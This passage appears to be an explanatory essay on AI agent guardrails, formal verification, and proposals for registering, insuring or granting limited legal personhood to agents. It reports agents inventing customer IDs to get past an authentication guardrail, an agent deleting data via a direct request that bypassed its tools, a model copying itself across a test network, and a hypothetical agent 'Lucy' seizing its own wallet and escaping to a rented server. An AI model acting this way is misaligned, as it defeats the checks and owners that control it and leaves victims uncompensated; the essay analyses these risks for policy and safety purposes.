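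They then studied three benchmarks in detail. τ²-Bench tests an airline's customer service agent, CAR-bench a voice assistant in a car, and MedAgentBench an assistant for medical records. MedAgentBench had no safety rules, so the researchers used AI models to write some. Across the three, ordinary code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. A simple check was enough for 88 of those 93, most often comparing the agent's request with a database. For example, the airline forbids cancelling a flight that the passenger has already taken, and a few lines of code can check whether the passenger has flown. The benchmark had relied on the model's instructions to enforce this rule.

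The table shows the results with OpenAI's GPT-5. "Violations" is the share of tasks in which the agent broke at least one enforceable rule when it had the rules only as instructions.

| Benchmark | Enforceable requirements | Violations without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
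| MedAgentBench | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the guardrails on, violations of these rules necessarily fell to zero, because the same code defines a violation and blocks it. More surprisingly, the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent can try something else when an error message explains which rule it broke, whereas an unguarded agent finishes with the wrong result. Task completion rose on both τ²-Bench and CAR-bench, but only the gain on CAR-bench is too large to be explained by chance.

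These results matter for negligence claims. If an airline's agent cancels and refunds a ticket that has already been used, the airline loses money that a few lines of code would have saved. An outsider harmed by a similar omission would have a strong argument that the deployer was careless, because Judge Learned Hand's formula weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected harm, and the burden here is tiny.

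The remaining requirements concern tone, made-up information, the order of a conversation and everyday judgement. τ²-Bench tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A passenger who writes "What are you going to do about this?" may or may not be asking for it. The researchers suggest an exact substitute, which blocks compensation until the customer replies with the single word "compensation". An exact rule mainly protects the party that wrote it. This one protects the airline from an overgenerous agent, but a stranded passenger who asks for the hotel bill back may get nothing and bear the loss.

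The 74% also comes from agents with a narrow job and a few tools. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had a set of precise rules that applied to all its tasks. That share would probably be much lower for a personal assistant that can visit any website and run any program.

### When blocking leaves the task undone

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one study of agents that handle customer transactions. A guardrail blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The survey calls this gap the *verifier tax*. When the guardrail blocked an agent for lack of authentication, the agent often made up a customer's ID and tried again.

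The two results may differ because the verifier tax study used two small open-weight models, while Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-5, which could probably make better use of an error message. Another system in the survey, Agent-C, makes the model produce a permitted action in place of a forbidden one, and it raised GPT-5's task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Telling an agent which actions are permitted seems to work better than only refusing forbidden ones.

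The airline guardrail may also be vulnerable to made-up IDs. It checks that a customer owns the ticket they want to cancel by comparing the ticket's owner with a user ID that the agent supplies. An agent acting for somebody else could pass the check by supplying the owner's ID. The rule can be enforced with certainty only if the ID comes from the airline's login system, where the model cannot change it.

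The survey also grades the reliability of its nine main claims. Seven received the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means that further research will probably produce substantially different figures. These include the verifier tax and the claim that exact rules achieve complete compliance in closed settings. Each rests on one or two studies in narrow fields. The grades apply to measurements and do not affect Ray's proof, but a proof cannot show how often an agent with a guardrail completes its work.

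### Can anyone guarantee a whole system?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that guarantees about a whole agent can only be probabilistic, because the model's output varies from run to run and the agent acts in an uncertain world, with faulty sensors and incomplete information. They prefer yes-or-no guarantees where these are achievable.

They propose three layers of checks and illustrate them with a robot in a care home. The first layer checks that the robot's plan follows its instructions, such as not entering rooms during rest hours. The second checks the surroundings and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movement, including how hard its arm pushes. Each layer has a *contract*, which states how likely it is to do its job if the layer before it has done its own.

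If the three layers succeed with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all of them succeed is at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

If each of the three layers succeeds 99% of the time, the whole system succeeds at least 97% of the time. In the worst case, the failures never coincide, so their 1% chances add up to 3%. The formula doesn't assume that the layers fail independently, which is useful because one AI model may do part of the work in several layers.

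Variation in a model's output is a weaker reason to doubt that guardrails can enforce rules with certainty than uncertainty about the world is. A guardrail that enforces a spending cap can correctly allow or block every possible request, so more variation in the model's output only changes how often the guardrail has to step in. Uncertainty about the world is a real problem for any rule that depends on outside facts. If an airline's system wrongly lists a fare as refundable, a guardrail that checks that field will approve the nonrefundable ticket every time.

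The two kinds of guarantee are also useful together, because one limits how often losses happen and the other limits how large they are. Suppose each of the three layers in a booking assistant works 99.9% of the time. At most 0.3% of bookings then fail. If a cap limits each loss to $600, the average loss is at most 0.3% × $600, or $1.80 a booking. An insurer could set a premium from the failure rate and the cap together, but not from the failure rate alone.

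Getting a trustworthy failure rate is the hard part. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's steps depend on one another, which violates the assumptions of standard statistical methods. A company would also have to remeasure the rate whenever it changed the model, which many companies do several times a year.

### Exact rules with measured uncertainty

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that uses exact rules to track data through an agent's actions and gives each uncertain fact a probability. The guardrail blocks an action if the highest possible risk of a violation is above a set limit.

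In one example, an employee asks an agent to remove confidential details from one file, combine it with a second file and send the result to a supplier. A classifier gives the first file a 90% chance of being sensitive and the second a 20% chance. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. An exact rule classifies the combined file as sensitive if the second file is sensitive, or if the first is sensitive and the redaction failed.

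If all these facts were independent, the chance that the first file leaks something would be 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and the total risk would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2, or 27.2%. But the redaction tool's failures may all be on sensitive files, which would raise the first risk to 10%. The two sources of risk may also never occur together, which would leave no overlap to subtract. The highest possible risk is therefore 10% + 20%, or 30%. If the company blocks anything at 30% or more, it will stop the email if it uses this highest figure but send it if it assumes independence.

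People underestimate risk when they treat repeated checks as independent. A redaction tool that missed a name the first time will probably miss it again, so running a tool with a 10% failure rate twice leaves the risk near 10%, rather than the 1% expected from independent checks.

Adding up the risks also catches cases that a per-message threshold misses. Suppose one message has a 45% chance of containing company secrets and another has a 25% chance. A guardrail that blocks only messages above 50% lets both through, although the chance that at least one contains secrets could be as high as 70%.

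In tests on records of agents using files and tools, the method caught every action whose highest possible risk exceeded the limit, and at least 98% of its blocks were justified. It took about a quarter of a second on average. But the researchers generated the classifier's probabilities at random, so the tests show that the calculation works, not that a company can get accurate probabilities for it.

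The method also assumes that attackers cannot make the classifier or the redaction tool fail more often. Ray's experiment with the fake administrator's approval shows how fragile that assumption can be. The worst-case risk also keeps growing during long tasks. If an agent merges ten files that each have a 10% chance of being sensitive, that risk reaches 100%, and the guardrail has to block the result or ask a person.

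### Proving that the guardrail works

A guardrail is software and can have bugs. Suppose the payments guardrail has recorded $450 of spending against a $600 cap when two transfers of $150 arrive at the same instant. If it checks both against the old total, it allows both, and spending reaches $750. Another bug might let the agent enter a transfer of minus $500, which would lower the recorded total and let the agent spend more.

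A proof can cover every possible input to a program, unlike testing, which tries only some. In *formal verification*, someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what a program should do, and then proves that the code meets it. A small program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a realistic compiler for the programming language C, as an early success from 2005.

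Such proofs used to take too much expert labour for most software. Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, because a model can write the proofs and a small checker will reject every invalid one. People therefore have to trust the checker but not the AI.

If AI does make proofs easy to produce, a deployer can reasonably consider proving a guardrail correct, especially since a spending cap is far simpler than an operating system.

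A proof guarantees only the property that was proved, under the conditions that were assumed. Suppose someone proves that a payments guardrail cannot crash from a memory error as long as it handles one transfer at a time. The guardrail could still crash when it handles two transfers at once, and its transfer limit could still be wrong.

### Whether the specification says what people need

A proof shows that code meets its specification, but a person still has to make sure the specification matches what people want. A traveller who says "nothing over $600" may mean the fare, or the fare with a suitcase. If the specification limits only the fare, a fully verified guardrail will allow a $590 ticket with an $80 baggage fee.

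AI models can help with the translation, but they have often produced rules that look right and mean something else. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o turned descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatically correct 96.1% of the time but captured the intended meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model captured the meaning 34.2% of the time. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and would probably do better. This type of error is still worrying, because a guardrail that enforces the wrong rule will report no problems.

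Software can find some mistakes in a specification. For example, it can check whether a rule could ever block anything, since a rule that never does probably contains an error. Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every rule in a sufficiently powerful language, but a program can for a simpler language that still expresses spending caps and revocation. Deployers therefore have a reason to write rules in the simpler language. No such check would detect a cap of $6,000 where the user asked for $600, but the user might spot the mistake if shown a few purchases that the rule would allow and a few it would block.

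### Whether every path passes through the guardrail

Even a perfect guardrail can't stop actions that bypass it, so every action the agent takes must pass through the check. Security engineers call this requirement *complete mediation*. The agent at PocketOS, for example, sent its deletion request directly to Railway. A guardrail around the agent's usual tools would not have stopped that request unless it also covered direct connections to the internet.

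Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Craft to Constitution* that popular tools for building agents leave this to the developer. In OpenAI's AgentKit, for instance, a developer places guardrail and approval steps in a diagram of the agent's work. If someone later adds a second way to issue refunds and forgets the approval step, refunds can go out that way without approval. Such gaps may be common. Dantas and colleagues describe a program that checks these diagrams, and 55% of the 18 it examined failed a rule about human checkpoints.

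Xu and colleagues propose a separate core program, similar to the kernel of an operating system, that applies the rules to everything the agent does. The developer would write the rules once instead of having to remember them at every step. The design is sensible, but it is still a proposal, and the core program can only control actions that go through it. An agent that can write and run its own code could open a connection that bypasses the core program unless the surrounding system blocks that too.

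Giving an agent fewer ways to act makes complete mediation easier. In one version of MedAgentBench, the agent could write its own web requests to the medical records system, and it broke at least one enforceable rule in 39% of tasks. When it had to use eight fixed tools, few enough for an engineer to check each one, that figure fell to 23% before the researchers added any guardrails. The share of tasks it completed also fell, from 64% to 59%.

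A general assistant with a web browser can take far too many routes to guard individually, so the safest place for a rule is often where all the routes meet. The assistant might try to pay through an app, a website or a program it wrote itself, but if it has access to only one card, the bank that issued the card must approve every payment. The bank can then enforce a $600 limit without knowing which route the assistant took.

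## Proposals to register AI agents or make them legal persons

A card issuer can enforce a $600 limit without knowing who is behind an AI agent, but someone who has already lost money to the agent needs to know, because a court can only order a person or a company to pay. Courts have held companies responsible for what their AI systems do without giving the software any legal status, but this helps only victims who can identify the company.

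### Agents without an owner

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running for years, and then it harms someone. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, describes another way an agent could end up without an owner. An experimental agent called Lucy, which has web access, an email account and a cryptocurrency wallet, moves its funds to a new wallet that only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Nobody who encounters the copy can tell where it came from.

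Lopez, head of the AI Rights Institute, which works on legal frameworks for AI, points out that California could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in because the agents belonged to OpenAI. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy unveiled on October 1 would hold the companies behind AI agents liable for hacking, but it too would work only where there is a company to hold liable.

Nobody has yet documented an agent like Lucy, as Lopez acknowledges, but one of the skills it would need, copying itself to other computers, does exist. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported in October 2026 that an openly available model had copied itself to all eight machines of a test network in four out of five trials. The testers had made each machine trivially easy to break into, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do against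 defended computers.

When an AI agent's owner dies, the agent passes to the heirs, because software is property. In England, the property of a dissolved company goes to the Crown. Anyone the agent later harms may still have nobody to claim against. Heirs who have never heard of the agent can hardly have been careless with it, and the Crown can disclaim property it does not want. If the dead owner set the agent up carelessly, the victim could claim against the estate, but the heirs may have divided it up long before the harm occurs.

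### A registered person behind every agent

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a system meant to ensure that no agent can do business without a liable person behind it. Each agent would have an entry in an independent registry that ties it to an identified person or company. The registry would refuse any agent whose ownership is unclear, including one set up to act on its own behalf. The public entry would not name the owner, but the registrar would know the name and disclose it when the law required.

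The owner signs a mandate that sets out what the agent may do, partly in ordinary language and partly in code. A guardrail, which Blycha and colleagues call the *legal interlock*, checks each action against the mandate before the agent takes it. It can allow the action, block it, send it to a responsible person or pass it to a central record system for a decision. When the agent deals with another organisation, it presents a signed credential, and that organisation's software checks that the credential is genuine, is still valid and covers the transaction.

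To stop agents that no longer have an owner, credentials expire and a mandate can require the agent to check in regularly. In one example, an agent has to check in five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and it buys none if nobody answers. Once a credential has expired or the agent has missed too many check-ins, every participating bank, airline or shop would refuse to deal with it, so nobody would have to find the agent or switch it off. Cancelling an agent's authority also cancels the credentials of any agents it has created, and a copy of an agent needs its own registry entry before it can act.

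This could also help with apparent authority, which can continue after a traveller decides to stop using an assistant. Under AULA, the airline's software would reject the assistant's orders once it received the cancellation, or when the credential expired if that came first.

The check-in protects against an owner's death only if a living person has to answer. Blycha and colleagues mostly describe agents checking in with the central record system, which is software and could keep answering after the owner died. In that case, the expiry date is the main safeguard. A sample message in the paper, dated September 11, 2026, shows an agent that may spend up to 50,000 Australian dollars until the end of December. If its owner died on the day of the message, the agent could keep buying for almost 16 weeks unless somebody reported the death. Monthly renewals would shorten that period, although owners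 with many agents might soon renew them all without reviewing them.

### Where nobody checks

AULA depends on people refusing to deal with unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues admit that AULA cannot stop someone from running a copied model on hardware outside the system, but they expect the harm to shrink as more agents are registered. They also note that any organisation can adopt the refusal rule on its own, much as a bank refuses to open accounts for people it cannot identify.

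A bank that refuses unregistered agents protects its own customers even if every other bank accepts them. But refusal works much less well against an agent that can choose among providers. Suppose 95 out of 100 hosting companies turn away unregistered agents. An agent like Lucy needs only one server and can rent it from one of the other five, so the refusals might barely slow it down.

A company also has to recognise an agent before it can refuse it. If an unregistered agent logs in with a stolen password, it may look like a human customer, and banks already struggle to tell the two apart. Refusal is a structural protection only if every service the agent needs checks credentials and the agent cannot pass as a human or use someone else's credential. Otherwise, the protection is probabilistic. Blycha and colleagues likewise say that the whole design layers safeguards to make unlawful acts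 less likely without eliminating them.

Most of AULA is still a proposal. Researchers are running a version in simulations at a supercomputing centre to compare the harm agents cause under AULA and under existing controls, but there are no published results. Blycha and colleagues say the architecture could prevent some failures "by construction", but acknowledge that this is a design claim that still needs a formal specification and an account of possible attacks. The protocol that organisations would use to check each other's agents is also unfinished. The proposal has commercial interests behind it, as two companies, Nooriam and LexChip, have filed patent applications on the architecture, and Nooriam maintains its open protocols.

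Simpler registers will probably come first. On November 10, the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service, a project meant to show who is behind an agent, roughly as domain names and security certificates do for websites. Singapore is exploring a similar use of the domain name system. These projects could help a victim find the right defendant, but an agent with a verified name may still exceed its authority.

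A registry entry also doesn't show that the owner can pay. Someone could register an agent in the name of a company with $100 in the bank. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach, whose proposal Blycha and colleagues discuss, would address this with three levels of registration. The highest would require a *surety bond*, a guarantee that money will be available if the registered party does not pay.

### A company for the agent

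The other proposal is to make the agent itself answerable. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that legal personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society puts together to solve a practical problem, not a property to discover inside an entity. Society can assign some parts of the bundle without the others, so an AI agent could be sued and penalized without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. It would need an "address", a stable way for others to identify it, contact it and make it face the consequences of what it does.

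Leibo and colleagues take their main precedent from maritime law. Ships can do enormous damage, and their owners are often abroad or hidden behind several companies. Courts therefore allow a claim against the ship itself. If the owner does not defend the claim, the court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the victim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly take an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software.

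The comparison with ships is imperfect. A ship is valuable and has to come into port, whereas an agent's software may have no resale value, and stopping one copy does not stop the others. If only the agent has the key to its wallet, a court may be unable to reach the money. The closest equivalent to a port would be a hosting company that runs the agent or an exchange that converts its cryptocurrency to dollars, because a court can give orders to both. Legal personhood may also add little, since the US government already brings forfeiture cases against property itself, including one against about 69,370 bitcoin, without treating the property as a person. Private victims generally cannot bring such cases, however, so they would need a new kind of claim.

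Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, makes the strongest case for limited personhood because his design uses existing company law. The agent would work through an operating company set up for a stated purpose. That company could own assets, sign contracts and appear in court. A human-controlled holding company would sit above it, and people could inspect what the operating company did and reverse the arrangement if it went badly. Brensing says a pilot with EU limited companies is under development.

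This design works well when an agent outlives its owner, because a company survives its founder's death. Its shares pass to the heirs, and it keeps its name, registered office and bank account, so the victim knows whom to sue. The design may also avoid laws against AI personhood, such as those in Idaho and Utah, because the legal person is the company and not the software.

It does much less about Lucy. Nobody would have formed a company for a copy that escaped to a rented server, or entered it in AULA's registry. Both proposals cover only agents whose makers cooperate at the start. Leibo and colleagues' approach could in theory reach an agent that is already loose, but only if a court could find its money or the computer it runs on.

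### A $50,000 stake and a $2 million loss

According to Brensing, the researchers Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh point out that suing an agent makes sense only if it has assets in its own name that a court can seize. The money could come from the agent's earnings, from insurance, or from a *stake*, which is a sum someone deposits in advance to pay claims.

Suppose an AI booking agent has its own company, whose only asset is a $50,000 stake. One weekend it sells 1,000 travellers unusable tickets at $2,000 each, and the $2 million cannot be recovered from whoever received it. The table shows what the travellers would collect under different arrangements if they won their case.

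| What stands behind the agent | Total paid | Each traveller receives | Loss left with the travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stake alone | $50,000 | $50 | $1.95 million |
| The stake and a holding company with $400,000 that guarantees the agent's debts | $450,000 | $450 | $1.55 million |
| The stake and $1 million of liability insurance | $1.05 million | $1,050 | $950,000 |
| The stake and $2 million of liability insurance | $2 million | $2,000 | None |

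In the first row, the agent is fully liable, but the travellers still bear 97.5% of the loss. The guarantee matters in the second row because the owners of a limited company normally lose only what they have put into it. Brensing relies on the holding company to provide ultimate human liability, but a holding company is usually a limited company too. Unless the holding company guarantees the agent's debts and has money of its own, the travellers recover nothing more.

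A small stake also gives the agent's company less reason to be careful. Suppose better testing would cost $30,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of the $2 million disaster from 3% to 1%. The testing would prevent an average loss of $40,000 a year (2% × $2 million), so it is worth buying. But the company can lose at most $50,000, so the testing would save it an average of only $1,000 a year (2% × $50,000), and it would rather keep the $30,000.

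Insurance can correct this if the insurer sees what the company does and charges accordingly. A premium that only covers the average loss on the $1.95 million above the stake would be $58,500 without the testing and $19,500 with it. Testing then saves the company $39,000 in premiums as well as the $1,000, which makes it worthwhile. An insurer that charges everyone the same premium gives the company no added reason to test.

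Insurance is also cheaper than a stake large enough to cover the whole loss. If capital costs the company 5% a year, setting aside $2 million costs $100,000 a year, several times the premium for a well-tested agent. A sensible rule might therefore require a modest stake, which works like an insurance deductible, and insurance for the rest.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes that agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and trade as equals with humans. Because new agents have no assets, they would pledge their *reputation* instead of money. Reputation here is a public score based on past work, and an agent that defaulted would lose some of it. The score might help other agents decide whom to trade with, but it would not compensate anyone for a loss. And because anyone can create a new identity in Xu's system without permission, an agent with a ruined score could start again under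 another name, although it would have to earn trust again.

None of these arrangements compensates the victim of an agent that nobody registered or insured. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. Motor insurers fund it, and insured motorists ultimately pay through their premiums. Insurers of AI agents could finance a similar fund. It would probably need to limit claims for purely financial losses, since blaming an untraceable agent for a made-up loss is much easier than faking a physical injury.

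### Shields for the makers

The most serious objection to these companies is that they could protect the people who create dangerous agents. In 2016, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already let someone set up a limited liability company run entirely by software. Lynn LoPucki replied a year later that such entities would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes. As the example above shows, a developer could put each risky agent in its own company with a $50,000 stake, keep the profits from those that succeed, and let the others go bankrupt.

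Brensing answers that his operating companies would have a limited purpose, remain under human control and operate openly. He adds that newer laws on disclosing a company's real owners have dealt with part of LoPucki's concern. That has been less true in the United States since March 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies formed there from the disclosure duty Brensing has in mind. Disclosure also only identifies the developer, who still owes the victims nothing beyond the stake.

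Roman law suggests a better reply. In Rome, an enslaved person was not a legal person but could trade with a fund called the *peculium* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*). Creditors could usually claim from the master only up to the value of that fund, but could claim the full debt if the master had ordered the transaction. A modern rule could likewise limit the maker's liability to the stake unless the maker had directed the harmful act. It could also add an exception for carelessness, so that a developer that carelessly let an agent escape would owe the whole loss.

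Mukherjee and Chang oppose personhood for AI. They want courts to focus on the people who shaped the software, using the system's objectives, predictive abilities and safety measures as evidence of the developer's or user's own fault. This avoids creating a legal person that could shield those people from liability. The approach is sound when they can be identified, which is most of the time, but it doesn't help when an agent's origin is unknown.

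### Penalties for something without a body

Kolt doubts that penalties deter software, and making an agent a legal person would not by itself resolve that doubt. Xu, who wants agents to be independent, concedes that they cannot feel shame, go to prison or pay a fine "in any meaningful way". Mukherjee and Chang note that lawyers have long had similar doubts about corporations.

The usual reply is that fines work on corporations because shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs. This reasoning applies to Brensing's structure as long as the humans in the holding company have enough at risk, but not to an ownerless agent, because no human loses anything when a court takes all the agent's money.

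The better argument for limited personhood is that it could provide a way to compensate victims and stop the agent, even if the agent doesn't care about being punished. The argument from deterrence is weaker. An agent that needs money to keep running might learn to avoid behavior that leads to fines, but it might equally learn to hide its money, and a developer who built in a strong wish to survive would have made the agent harder to shut down.

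### What insurers cover

Insurers have so far added AI exclusions to general policies and offered a few specialised AI policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If an insurer adds the broadest of them to a company's general liability policy, the policy no longer covers injury, property damage or claims such as defamation that arise from generative AI. Most current AI agents run on generative models. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, which would remove cover for almost any claim connected with AI.

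These exclusions would make little difference to the traveller with the $2,400 ticket, because general liability insurance does not normally cover purely financial losses. The deployer would need professional liability insurance, which would pay only if the deployer were legally liable. Many older policies do not mention AI, so whether they cover an agent's mistake depends on ordinary wording written without agents in mind.

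Specialised insurance exists but is narrow. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. The policy may pay if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, for example. If a booking agent had always got one ticket in a thousand wrong, such an error alone would not trigger this kind of cover, because the agent's performance would not have declined.

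Insurers are cautious partly because copies of one model can fail together. If 1,000 insured agents each have an independent 1% chance of a $2 million loss in a year, the insurer can expect about ten losses, or $20 million, and can charge each owner a little over $20,000. If all 1,000 agents share a flaw that an attacker discovers, losses could reach $2 billion within hours. The average annual loss may be the same in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive a $2 billion loss. An insurer can limit its total payout for any one event, but victims then bear any losses above that limit.

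Compulsory insurance would therefore require insurers willing to sell it, and perhaps a government guarantee for the largest losses. It would fit well with registration. Blycha and colleagues expect that insurers may ask for an independent evaluation and a written mandate before they cover an agent. A registry could end an agent's credential on the day its insurance lapsed. An agent whose owner had died would then lose access to participating businesses once nobody paid the premium.
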